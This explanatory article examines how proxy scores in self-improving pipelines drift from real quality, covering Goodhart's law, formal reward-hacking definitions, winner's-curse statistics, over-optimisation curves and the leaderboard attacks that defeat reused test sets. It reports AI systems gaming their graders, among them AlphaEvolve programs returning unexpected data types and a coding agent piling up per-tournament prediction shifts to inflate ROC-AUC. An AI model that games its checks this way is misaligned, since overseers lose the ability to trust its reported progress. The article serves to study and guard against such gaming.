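# Metric gaming in self-improving automated pipelines: how scores drift away from the quality they were meant to track

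## How a self-improving pipeline keeps score

A self-improving pipeline is an automated process that proposes changes to itself or to something it makes, scores each change without human help, and keeps the changes that score best. Engineers use such pipelines to rewrite the instructions they give to language models, search for better algorithms, run machine-learning experiments overnight, and let coding agents revise their own source code. The score these pipelines use, called the proxy score, stands in for the intended quality, which is what people want from the product and is usually expensive or slow to measure. For example, a support desk may want customers' messages to reach the right team next month, but tonight it can only measure how many of a hundred old messages would have reached the right team.

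The score-quality gap is the part of a gain in the proxy score that isn't matched by a gain in the intended quality. If the score rises by ten points while the service improves by four, the gap is six. A gap can open even if the pipeline has no bugs and no component is trying to cheat.

### One round of the loop

At the support desk, a language model sorts messages into categories such as billing, delivery and returns. A prompt, the written instruction that goes with every message, tells the model how to sort. The desk also has the hundred old messages, each with its correct category, and a program that uses them to improve the prompt. One pass of that program is a round:

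1. Propose. The program gives a language model the current prompt (the incumbent) and some of the messages it got wrong, and requests a rewrite (the candidate).
2. Run. The sorting model works through the hundred messages under the candidate prompt.
3. Score. A grader, here a short script, compares each answer with the stored category and counts the matches.
4. Gate. A rule decides whether to accept the candidate. The simplest gate accepts any candidate that passes more tests than the incumbent.
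5. Keep or roll back. An accepted candidate becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise the old prompt stays.

If the incumbent passes 71 tests and the candidate passes 74, the candidate takes over, and the next rewrite has to beat 74. A rewrite that passes 73 is discarded even if it would have served customers better, because no step takes next month's messages into account.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, put the step in symbols. Let r(c, x) be 1 if the system handles case x correctly under prompt c, and 0 if it does not. Let f(c) be the average of r over all the cases the system might meet. Nobody can compute f, so for a candidate c′ and an incumbent c the loop takes n test cases and computes

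measured gain = (1/n) · Σ [r(c′, xᵢ) − r(c, xᵢ)]

and accepts the candidate if the result is above zero. With several candidates in a round, it takes the one with the largest measured gain. The true gain is f(c′) − f(c). Hu and Tang estimate it on a held-out set, meaning cases that the loop never uses to propose or select changes, and they call the excess of the measured gain over the held-out gain its overstatement. That is the score-quality gap, provided r itself is right. If some of the stored categories are wrong, an average over every message in the world will include the same mistakes.

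### Four kinds of pipeline, one loop

Prompt optimisers follow the support-desk pattern closely. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) describes an optimiser for medical records. The optimiser collects cases where the current prompt gives a wrong answer, or the answer changes when a model paraphrases the prompt. A language model uses those failures to write several candidate prompts, and the loop accepts the best one only if it scores higher than the current prompt. The paper calls its scoring cases a held-out evaluation set, but the failures used to write new prompts apparently come from those same cases, so the set cannot serve as an independent check.

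GEPA, another prompt optimiser, tests new prompts in two stages. According to *AdaGEPA* (2026), a new prompt must first beat its parent's average score on a small batch of cases. If it does, the optimiser runs it on the full validation set. At the end of the search, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest validation average. During the search, it builds on prompts that hold the best score on at least some individual cases, because always building on the top scorer often traps the search in a local optimum, as *GEPA* (2025) explains.

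Evolutionary code search applies the loop to programs. In Google DeepMind's version, AlphaEvolve, the user supplies a problem statement, a rough initial program and an evaluation function which, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the system cannot modify. Language models write variants of the program, and the function scores them. In the set-up that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly uses, each variant is a search procedure that runs for a fixed time and is scored by the best mathematical object it finds. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics paper built on AlphaEvolve, warns that the system optimises whatever the scoring code measures. The meaning of a result therefore depends on the test set, penalty terms, tie-breakers and stopping rule.

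In automated research, the pipeline changes an experiment. In Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), an AI agent edits one file of code that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes, and checks how well the model predicts text reserved for validation. It keeps the edit if the score improves and discards it otherwise, completing about a hundred experiments in a night. The evaluation code is in a separate file that the agent is told not to edit. *Rehearse* (2026) gives the same cycle as pseudocode and treats it as the standard form. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) adds a limit of one idea per experiment, a read-only scorecard, a saved version of every attempt, and a preference for the simpler of two equally good solutions.

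In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, while the underlying language model stays fixed. The system keeps an archive of agents instead of a single incumbent, and a new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Benchmark scores are used later to pick parents for the next generation, with preference given to high scorers with few descendants. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on the assumption that higher benchmark scores indicate better coding ability and hence a better ability to self-modify.

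Gates and archives differ from system to system, but in each the score that guides the search is also the score that people read as progress. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who work on self-improving agents at Cambridge, write that the test "does not merely measure progress, it defines it". This is true of selection, because the loop has no basis for choosing between two versions with equal scores. But the score may still miss real improvements, or rise when the system hasn't improved.

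### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered this problem before programmers did. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, Charles Goodhart wrote that a regularity seen in statistics will "tend to collapse" when policymakers try to use it as a means of control. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audit in British universities and drawing on a chapter by Keith Hoskin, gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

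Goodhart claimed only that a regularity, an observed relation between quantities, tends to collapse under pressure. The popular wording is about the measure alone and is unqualified. Goodhart's version is more useful for pipelines. At the support desk, the regularity is that, among prompts people wrote by hand, those that passed more tests also served customers better. The gate puts pressure on that relation, and how much pressure it can withstand is an open question in each case. Taken literally, the popular wording would mean that the test suite was worthless from the first round, which is too strong.

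In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note that the law is now read more broadly, perhaps so broadly that the term has become ambiguous, and that Campbell's law, on the corruption of social indicators used to decide policy, arguably came first. They stay close to the 1975 wording and say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their model, a regulator cannot act on the goal G directly, so it admits only states whose proxy M reaches some threshold. In the simple prompt loop, the threshold is the incumbent's score, which rises with every acceptance. They distinguish four variants of the effect.

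| Variant | How the relation fails | In the prompt-rewriting loop |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise in it | A rewrite wins 74 to 71 because three borderline messages happened to fall its way |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the old relation no longer holds | Extra instructions help for a page or two; the loop continues to forty pages, which suit the short test messages and ruin the sorting of long ones |
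| Causal | The regulator intervenes in a way that changes the proxy without the goal | The script accepts only one-word answers, so the program adds "answer in one word" and gains nine passes with no better sorting |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals works on the proxy | The model that writes the candidates pursues acceptance for its own sake, finds the stored answers and copies them into the prompt |

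Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable, because in their simplest model the measure M is the goal G plus random noise, and any inexact measure will diverge from the goal at the top of its range. Only the adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. The variants often occur together. For example, a forty-page prompt may also contain some lucky guesses.

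### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, wanted to know when optimising a proxy could make things worse at all. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and a reward function gives points for them. In words, a proxy is hackable if there are two policies that it ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way. In symbols, let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under reward function R₁, and J₂(π) the same under R₂. The pair R₁, R₂ is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if there exist π and π′ in Π such that

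J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward R₁ is hackable with respect to the true reward R₂ if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the score but lowers the quality. A proxy that gives two policies the same score when their quality differs can still be unhackable, as long as it never scores the worse policy higher.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth one point. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth twice as much. Leaving something out of a score can therefore be harmless, but it causes trouble when the omitted things are together worth more than something the score includes.

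Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes all small variations around some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank the policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. For a finite set, an unhackable proxy of neither kind always exists, subject to a small technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added. The finite result applies to a prompt loop, which compares finitely many prompts, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular set of a hundred test messages provides an unhackable proxy.

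The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One reversed pair anywhere makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever visit that pair, and they stress that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser test in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this test, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy did. At the support desk, the proxy would be hackable if the top-scoring prompt served customers worse than the prompt the desk started with. This is closer to what an operator fears, but it excludes cases where a pipeline's score rises for months while quality stays the same.

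In ordinary use, "reward hacking" also covers that case. It means raising the proxy score without improving the intended quality, or while lowering it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort the methods by what they exploit. Some inflate surface features such as length, while others reach a right answer by a shortcut, take advantage of a judge's biases, or alter the tests and logs. Wang and colleagues also define a "proxy gap" as the true reward of a single output minus its proxy reward. The score-quality gap instead concerns gains from one version to another. A grader that is always five points too generous creates a proxy gap on every output but adds nothing to the score-quality gap, because the five points cancel when versions are compared.

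### Four causes of the same rising line

Suppose the support desk's dashboard shows the prompt's score rising from 71 to 78, but customers notice no difference. The rise could have at least four causes.

A higher score may be random noise. Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and a hundred messages are only a sample, so an unchanged prompt might score 71 on Monday and 74 on Tuesday. For a single prompt fixed in advance, these errors can raise or lower the score, and they shrink with more cases or repeated runs. But when a gate picks the highest of several noisy scores, that score tends to be too high.

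A measurement error, by contrast, recurs on every run. If the answer key files some refund requests under delivery, or the script counts an empty answer as a pass, ten thousand more runs will only repeat the fault, and someone has to find it and repair the grader.

Overfitting can happen even when the grader is entirely correct. The prompt now sorts the seven newly passing messages properly, but it does so with rules that fit these hundred messages and few others, such as "anything that mentions Leeds is a delivery complaint". Testing the prompt on messages from outside the loop would quickly expose the Leeds rule. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) raises the concern of overfitting in agents that repeatedly optimise against a fixed evaluation, and explores whether they could choose which changes to carry forward without scoring candidates on tasks.

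Deliberate exploitation means that the system proposing the changes aims to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. It is the hardest of the four to establish, because the finished product can look the same either way. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes AlphaEvolve programs that trick the evaluation function into giving a high score by returning an unexpected type of data. A search that makes many variations and keeps the highest-scoring ones can arrive at such a program by accident. This is reward hacking that relies on a measurement error, but it involves no intent. Calling it deliberate requires evidence of how the change came about, such as the files the system read beforehand or the reasons it recorded for the edit. Fixing one fault in the grader may stop accidental reward hacking, but a system that deliberately targets the grader can look for another fault.

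### Where a score can come loose

- Selection: the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.
- Repetition: the same cases decide round after round, and the product gradually moulds itself to them.
- Scoring code and labels: a bug in the script or a wrong reference answer rewards the wrong behaviour every time it runs.
- Counting: duplicate cases, a changed denominator or a badly chosen average can move the total while the work stays the same.
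- Model graders: a language model that judges answers may favour length or a confident tone, and candidates can acquire both.
- Self-written tests: a system that writes its own tests can write ones that its own mistakes pass.
- Ageing checks: a test that once separated good versions from bad can turn into a stale check, which still runs and reports results but no longer tells them apart.

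## Why choosing the highest score inflates it

When the support desk tries fifty rewrites of its prompt and keeps the top scorer, the winner is probably both better and luckier than the average rewrite. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value.

### How much of the winner's score is luck

Suppose that each candidate's score is its quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. A score of 5 then means five points above the average candidate. Under these assumptions, the best estimate of a candidate's quality is its score times a constant, namely the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. Because the error is independent of quality, the covariance is just var(quality), while the variance of the score is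 var(quality) + var(error). Hence

expected quality of the winner = its score × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

The formula applies to the winner as to any other candidate, because once the winner's own score is known, the other candidates' scores add no information about its quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a version that allows nonzero averages. They also show that the formula holds approximately when the errors are not normally distributed, as long as they are small and quality is still normally distributed.

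If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and error a standard deviation of 2, the fraction is 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth, and the scores have a standard deviation of √5, about 2.24. On average, the highest of 50 normal draws is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24 above it.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Score minus quality | Best quality in the pool |
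|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 3.2 |

Four fifths of the highest-scoring candidate's lead is error, and a luckier candidate usually outscores the best one in the pool. Making the search twenty times larger raises the selected candidate's score by 2.2 points but its quality by only 0.4.

The money would be better spent on more accurate measurement. If the desk scores each of fifty candidates four times, with independent errors, and averages the results, the standard deviation of the error falls to 1 and the fraction rises to one half. The winner then has a score of about 3.2 and a quality of about 1.6. Those 200 evaluations find a better prompt than scoring 1,000 candidates once each, although the winning score on the dashboard is much lower. This gain depends on the errors being independent. Running the same hundred messages four times averages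 out the model's variation from run to run, but it doesn't correct for the luck of which hundred messages the desk stored.

Only the score used to select the prompt is inflated. If the desk tests the winner of fifty on new messages, the new error is zero on average, so the expected score drops from 5.0 to 1.0. The prompt is no worse than before, though an engineer might conclude from the drop that it has broken.

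### When a larger gap turns into a decline

In the table, quality rises even as the excess of score over quality grows from 4.0 to 5.8. With independent normal errors, a higher score always means higher expected quality, however noisy the scoring, because the fraction is positive. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same observation about their regressional variant. Noise of this kind makes progress look faster than it is, but can't reverse it.

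Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, therefore separates disagreement between a grader and the true task from a loss of performance. For Wahi, the sign of over-optimisation is a step where the proxy score rises while independently measured performance falls. A team that tracks only the difference between the two can't tell whether performance is falling or just improving more slowly than the score.

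Quality falls only if very high scores come from worse candidates than moderately high scores do. A rare bug in the grader can cause this. Suppose the grader adds 100 points to one candidate in a thousand, regardless of quality. The chance that a search includes such a candidate is about 5% with fifty candidates and about 63% with 1,000. When it does, the winner is usually a roughly average candidate, so the winner's expected quality drops from about 1.0 to about 0.6 as the search grows. The error in this example is still independent of quality, but it is no longer normally distributed because it has a few enormous values.

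### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall of quality in language models using reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies.

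They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, the model itself is trained to produce answers that the proxy scores highly. They measured both on one scale, the distance d, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's answers and the optimised ones. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.7 for 50 answers, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. Each further unit of distance therefore requires far more samples than the one before.

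The gain in gold score, R, followed a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to the data. The α term describes the early gains, and the β term describes the losses that build up later. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and declines more gently. The paper acknowledges that this second curve can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

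Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so more optimisation was possible before quality began to fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which the search reaches answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Reinforcement learning covered a much larger distance d than best-of-n sampling for the same gains and losses, so equal values of d don't mean equal pressure on the proxy.

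Their formula also estimates a team's gain from replacing the grader. If the team divides the distance into k equal stages and trains a fresh proxy for each, the final gold score rises by β·d·log k, provided that α and β stay the same and the stage distances add up to d. Fresh graders reduce the losses in the β term but not those already included in α.

The curves are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, and its gold score was 0.48. Among a hundred, the top answer by proxy score was about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The top proxy score rose at each step.

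These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which Gao and colleagues judged too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. They warned that the formulas might break down for stronger systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The formula also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although the study used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

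### Other shapes the curve can take

Outcomes other than a rise followed by a fall are possible. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) imagine ranking all of a model's possible outputs by proxy score. They distinguish four shapes that true quality can follow along that ranking, based on how it changes at the two ends.

| Quality as selection becomes stronger | At the bottom of the ranking, as the proxy score rises | At the top of the ranking, as the proxy score rises |
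|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Quality doesn't fall | Quality doesn't fall |
| Reward hacking: up, then down | Quality rises | Quality falls |
| "Reward grokking": down, then up | Quality falls | Quality rises |
| Immediate decline | Quality doesn't rise | Quality doesn't rise |

Under best-of-n sampling, the curve can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues also claim that it turns at most once for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose that the bottom half of the ranked candidates are useless and the rest work, except that most of the top 1% are useless because they exploit a fault in the grader. The top 0.01% exploit the fault but also work. The best of 7 then works about 92% of the time, the best of 500 about 6%, and the best of 50,000 about 99%. The claim holds if quality changes direction no more than once along the ranking. An operator who doesn't know whether that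 is true can't safely predict from one observed peak what a much larger search would find.

Khalaf and colleagues propose selecting less aggressively. Soft best-of-n sampling picks each output with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. They tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy that agreed with the true score except among its top scorers, where the true score fell as the proxy rose. Even when only the top 5% were affected, the best λ gave a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n did at about 50 samples or more.

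Finding the best λ or the best n requires a sample of outputs with both a proxy score and a true score. The support desk would have people check a few hundred results once, then use those checks to decide how many rewrites to compare in a round. However, the calibration is valid for only one source of candidates, and in a self-improving pipeline that source changes whenever the incumbent does.

### A wrong score can still rank correctly

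The size of a grader's errors is a poor guide to the harm they do. A grader that adds the same constant to every score still ranks the candidates perfectly, so, as Wahi points out, picking the highest-scoring of n candidates can't systematically lower quality, however large n is. The constant matters only if someone compares the score with an outside standard, such as a rule that a prompt may go live once it scores 90.

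Most graders neither rank perfectly nor fail completely, and a team may know only that scores and quality are correlated. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out how much a correlation guarantees. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and put both on a scale where that policy averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If optimisation raises the average proxy score to g, then

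true improvement ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

where χ² is another measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The term r·g is the proxy gain, discounted for the imperfect correlation. The other term is the most that an unlucky pattern of errors could take away, and it grows as the search moves further from the start.

For the fifty candidates in the opening example, r is 1/√5, or about 0.45. For best-of-n selection, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With n = 50, r·g is 1.0, the same quality found earlier, but the bound subtracts 3.9 from it. The correlation is therefore consistent with anything from a gain of 1.0, which normal errors would give, to a loss of 2.9. It guarantees some improvement for the best of four candidates but not for the best of five. A team that reports a correlation of 0.45 between its test suite and user satisfaction has shown that light selection will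 help, but has shown very little about heavy selection.

### A score that rises while quality falls every round

Quality can decline even without noise, bugs or odd error distributions. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a series of versions in which every update raises the score and lowers the quality, even though everything the grader reports about the tests is true.

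In their construction there are 2k tasks and a time limit of T steps. A program's true score is the number of tasks it eventually gets right. Its timed score is the number it gets right within T steps, which is how most benchmarks with a timeout work. Version pᵢ answers i tasks correctly at once, waits T + 1 steps before answering the next 2k − 2i correctly, and gets the last i wrong. Its timed score is therefore i and its true score 2k − i. For k = 5:

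| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| p₁ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| p₂ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| p₃ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| p₄ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| p₅ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that measures the timed score without error accepts all five updates. Each update makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong, but the second change doesn't lower the timed score because that answer was already too slow to count. Over k such updates, the timed score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k.

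The timed score in this example never overstates quality. It is too low at the start and exactly right at the end, when the program is half as good as it was. A team that looked only for undeserved passes would find none, but the score-quality gap is 2k points because the score rose by k while quality fell by k.

This is Proposition 2 of the paper, and it proves only that such a series can exist. A real search would also find updates that speed up one answer without making another worse, and the proof doesn't show how often a pipeline would follow the harmful series instead. But many pipelines have a time limit, including *autoresearch*, which uses five-minute training runs. It would accept a change that makes a model learn faster in the first five minutes but leaves it worse after five hours.

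Based on the example, Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the budget for each round fixed so that the loop stays fast, and occasionally re-evaluating with a larger budget. In the example, about twice the time limit is enough to reveal the slow answers. The re-evaluation has to include an early version as well as the current one, because the current version's score alone would not show the decline. With more time, p₃ scores 7 instead of the 3 shown on the dashboard, but p₀ scores 10 with the same extra time. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast quality could drift if the component that proposes changes adapted to the schedule of re-evaluations.

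### How a held-out set wears out

Testing a winner on fresh cases removes the inflation. Cases set aside for this purpose work for the first check. If they are reused, their reliability depends on whether the results of earlier checks influence what the pipeline tries next.

If the candidates are fixed in advance, one test set can serve a great many of them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from the standard bound: for k fixed candidates and n test cases, the probability that any measured error rate is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the bound puts a single candidate's measured error rate within 4.3 percentage points of the truth. For 1,000 candidates at once, the margin is 7.3 points, less than twice as wide.

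In a loop, each candidate depends on how the previous ones scored, and the bound no longer applies. Blum and Hardt demonstrate the consequences with an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit answers to hidden test cases and receive a score. The attacker needs no model and no data:

1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no answers, and note the score of each.
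2. Throw away the lists that scored below half.
3. For each test case, submit the majority answer among the remaining lists.

With 1,000 hidden cases, a list that survives step 2 is right about 51.3% of the time, purely by luck. The vote adds up these slight leanings towards the hidden answers, so by a normal approximation the combined list scores about 57% after 100 submissions and about 71% after 1,000. On new cases, the method is no better than tossing a coin. The inflation grows roughly with √(k/n), whereas for candidates fixed in advance the error grows only with √(log k / n).

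A pipeline can do something similar without an attacker. Suppose a program tries hundreds of small edits to the support desk's prompt and merges the ones that raise the held-out score by a message or two. Many of those edits don't improve the sorting. Each fits the held-out messages slightly by chance, and the merged prompt combines these chance fits. This can happen even if the program never has access to the held-out messages, because it chooses edits using several hundred scores computed from them.

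Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, limits this inflation by splitting the hidden test cases into two parts. It uses one part to calculate public scores during the contest and the other to rank the entries after the contest closes. The final ranking is sound as long as nobody uses it to prepare another entry, but the public scores that people rely on during the contest can still be inflated.

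### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, protects the running score by releasing less information. The operator chooses a step size η and then treats each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's error rate on the hidden cases.
2. Compare it with the best error rate published so far. For the first submission, treat that as infinite.
3. If the new rate is lower by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
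4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

With a step of 5 percentage points, submissions with error rates of 31%, 29%, 24% and 22% produce published figures of 30%, 30%, 25% and 25%. The entrant never learns that the second submission was slightly better than the first, so they cannot exploit the difference. Random lists all score close to 50%, so almost none of them would produce a new published figure.

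The proof counts possible histories. The published figure can fall only about 1/η times, which is twenty times in this example. A complete record of the contest therefore consists of a few dates and a few rounded values, and an entrant who works from that record can produce only a limited number of different submissions. Blum and Hardt apply the bound for fixed candidates to all of those at once. A smaller step shows finer improvements but allows more histories. With the best choice of step, the difference between the published figure and the true error rate of the best submission so far is, with high probability, at most of the order of

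(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions k appears only inside the logarithm. No method can do better than the order of √(log k / n), even for candidates fixed in advance.

The guarantee covers only the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt accept this restriction because earlier work had shown that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² submissions when each depends on earlier results. The guarantee is still enough for a gate, which only has to detect whether the best version has improved.

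*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that, because of the cube root, an error of 0.01 requires about a million hidden cases, compared with the roughly ten thousand that the usual square-root rule would suggest. For 10,000 cases and 1,000 submissions, the explicit bound in Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees accuracy only to within about 16 percentage points, even with a well-chosen step. For the support desk's hundred messages, it guarantees nothing useful. These are worst-case figures, and the Ladder may do considerably better in practice, as the 2015 critique acknowledges.

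The Ladder also fails if an entrant can start again. The same critique describes an attack that uses a new account for every submission, so each counts as a first submission and receives its actual score, rounded. A pipeline would have the same weakness if every branch or restarted run began with a fresh Ladder on the same hidden cases, so a project needs one Ladder for all its runs.

Another weakness of the Ladder is that it still has to publish a real score after any clear improvement. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) exploits this by adding features one at a time and noting which one caused the last jump in score. In a test where the hidden answers had been shuffled so that no feature could truly predict them, the attack found ten features that matched them by chance.

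*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) addressed the original method's limits by adding random noise to both the comparison and the published figure. With n cases, the error then shrinks as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. This suggests that an error of 0.01 requires about 100,000 cases instead of a million. Hardt also proved that no method whose published figures stay close to the measured error rates can improve on the n^(−1/3) rate, so a more trustworthy leaderboard requires some deliberate inaccuracy in the figures it publishes.

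Reusing a test set doesn't always inflate scores noticeably. When Blum and Hardt ran the Ladder on the real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, its ranking was very close to Kaggle's, with no statistically significant differences. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest. The attacks show how severe overfitting can become when submissions are designed to extract information from the scores. A self-improving pipeline lies somewhere between those attacks and the photo contest, because it makes far more submissions than most people would and every score affects what it tries next.

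A pipeline can also break the Ladder's assumptions in a way that a contest entrant can't. The support desk's program shows its language model the messages that the prompt got wrong. This reveals far more than a rounded total, so guarantees about published totals don't cover it. The desk would have to apply the Ladder to a separate set of messages and never show their texts or individual results to the model that writes the rewrites.

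Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, addresses the same problem for agents that propose their own successors, and prefers fresh cases to reused ones. Lu's conditions for trusting a successor's higher score include an error budget for the whole run, side-by-side tests of both versions on new cases, and an independently justified allowance for the difference between the evaluation and real use. These conditions are theoretical. The paper's experiment is on repairing small logic programs and doesn't test the conditions on a loop that chooses its own successors.

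An error budget limits the total risk of accepting a version that is no better. A support desk that accepts a 5% chance of one such mistake over the life of the pipeline could divide 5% by t(t + 1) in round t, which allows 2.5% in round one, 0.83% in round two and 0.42% in round three. The total never exceeds 5%, however many rounds the pipeline runs. But each round requires stronger evidence than the last to accept a version, and each uses up newly labelled messages. At a hundred messages per round, a hundred rounds would use 10,000.

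## How the gap changes over many rounds

A single round can overstate a gain by a few points. Over dozens of rounds, the gap between score and quality depends on how much real improvement is left to find and on whether later changes build on earlier ones that scored well through luck or shortcuts.

### Thirty-three rounds of tennis prediction

*How an autonomous coding loop gamed its own validation* (Oak, 2026) is a developer's first-hand account of a single pipeline run in March 2026, published with the code and data. Nick Oak started the pipeline in the morning and received a phone notification for each new record. By dinner, the records had become too good to believe.

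The pipeline predicted the winners of tennis matches. Its model, built with the machine-learning library XGBoost, learned from about 245,000 past matches. For each match, the model used about 230 numbers, including the difference between the players' Elo ratings, which come from chess. In each round, an AI coding agent read the instructions, the code and a log of earlier attempts, then edited the files that defined the ratings, features and models. Oak instructed the agent not to change the data, the tests or the gate. The gate retrained the model, computed the score and kept the change only if the score set a new record.

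The score was ROC-AUC, a common measure of prediction quality. For each match, the model predicts the probability that a designated player wins. ROC-AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen match that the designated player won than to a randomly chosen match they lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Oak computed ROC-AUC separately for 607 men's and 335 women's test matches and averaged the two results, so each women's match counted nearly twice as much as a men's match.

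| Rounds | What changed | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.7454 |
| 1–11 | Separate settings for men's and women's tennis; new features for court surface, form and stage of the tournament | 0.7609 |
| 12–15 | No improvement | 0.7609 |
| 16–29 | Specialist models for narrow groups of matches and, from round 22, for single tournaments | 0.7910 |
| 30–33 | Fixed shifts to the predictions for particular tournaments and stages | 0.8523 |

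The largest early gain, 0.0055, came in round 1, when the agent began using separate model settings for men and women. Changes like this have a basis in the sport and could plausibly help with matches outside the test set.

After four rounds without progress, the agents began adding specialist models for groups such as clay-court matches in the last sixteen. In round 22, an agent started assigning specialists to tournaments by name. For matches at Delray Beach, the pipeline used a specialist instead of the general model, although the test set contained perhaps five such matches. The number of specialists rose from 7 to 18 in that round, and the score rose by 0.0091.

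Each shift raised or lowered the designated player's log-odds of winning in every match at a given tournament, or at one stage of it. The shift for the Dubai quarter-finals was +3.75, which raises an even chance of winning to 98%. If the designated player won in three of the four quarter-finals, moving all four matches to the top of the ranking puts three wins above nearly every loss and one loss above nearly every win. On balance the score rises, although the model has learned nothing about who wins at tennis. By round 33 the agents had added 122 shifts for 942 matches, or about one for every eight matches.

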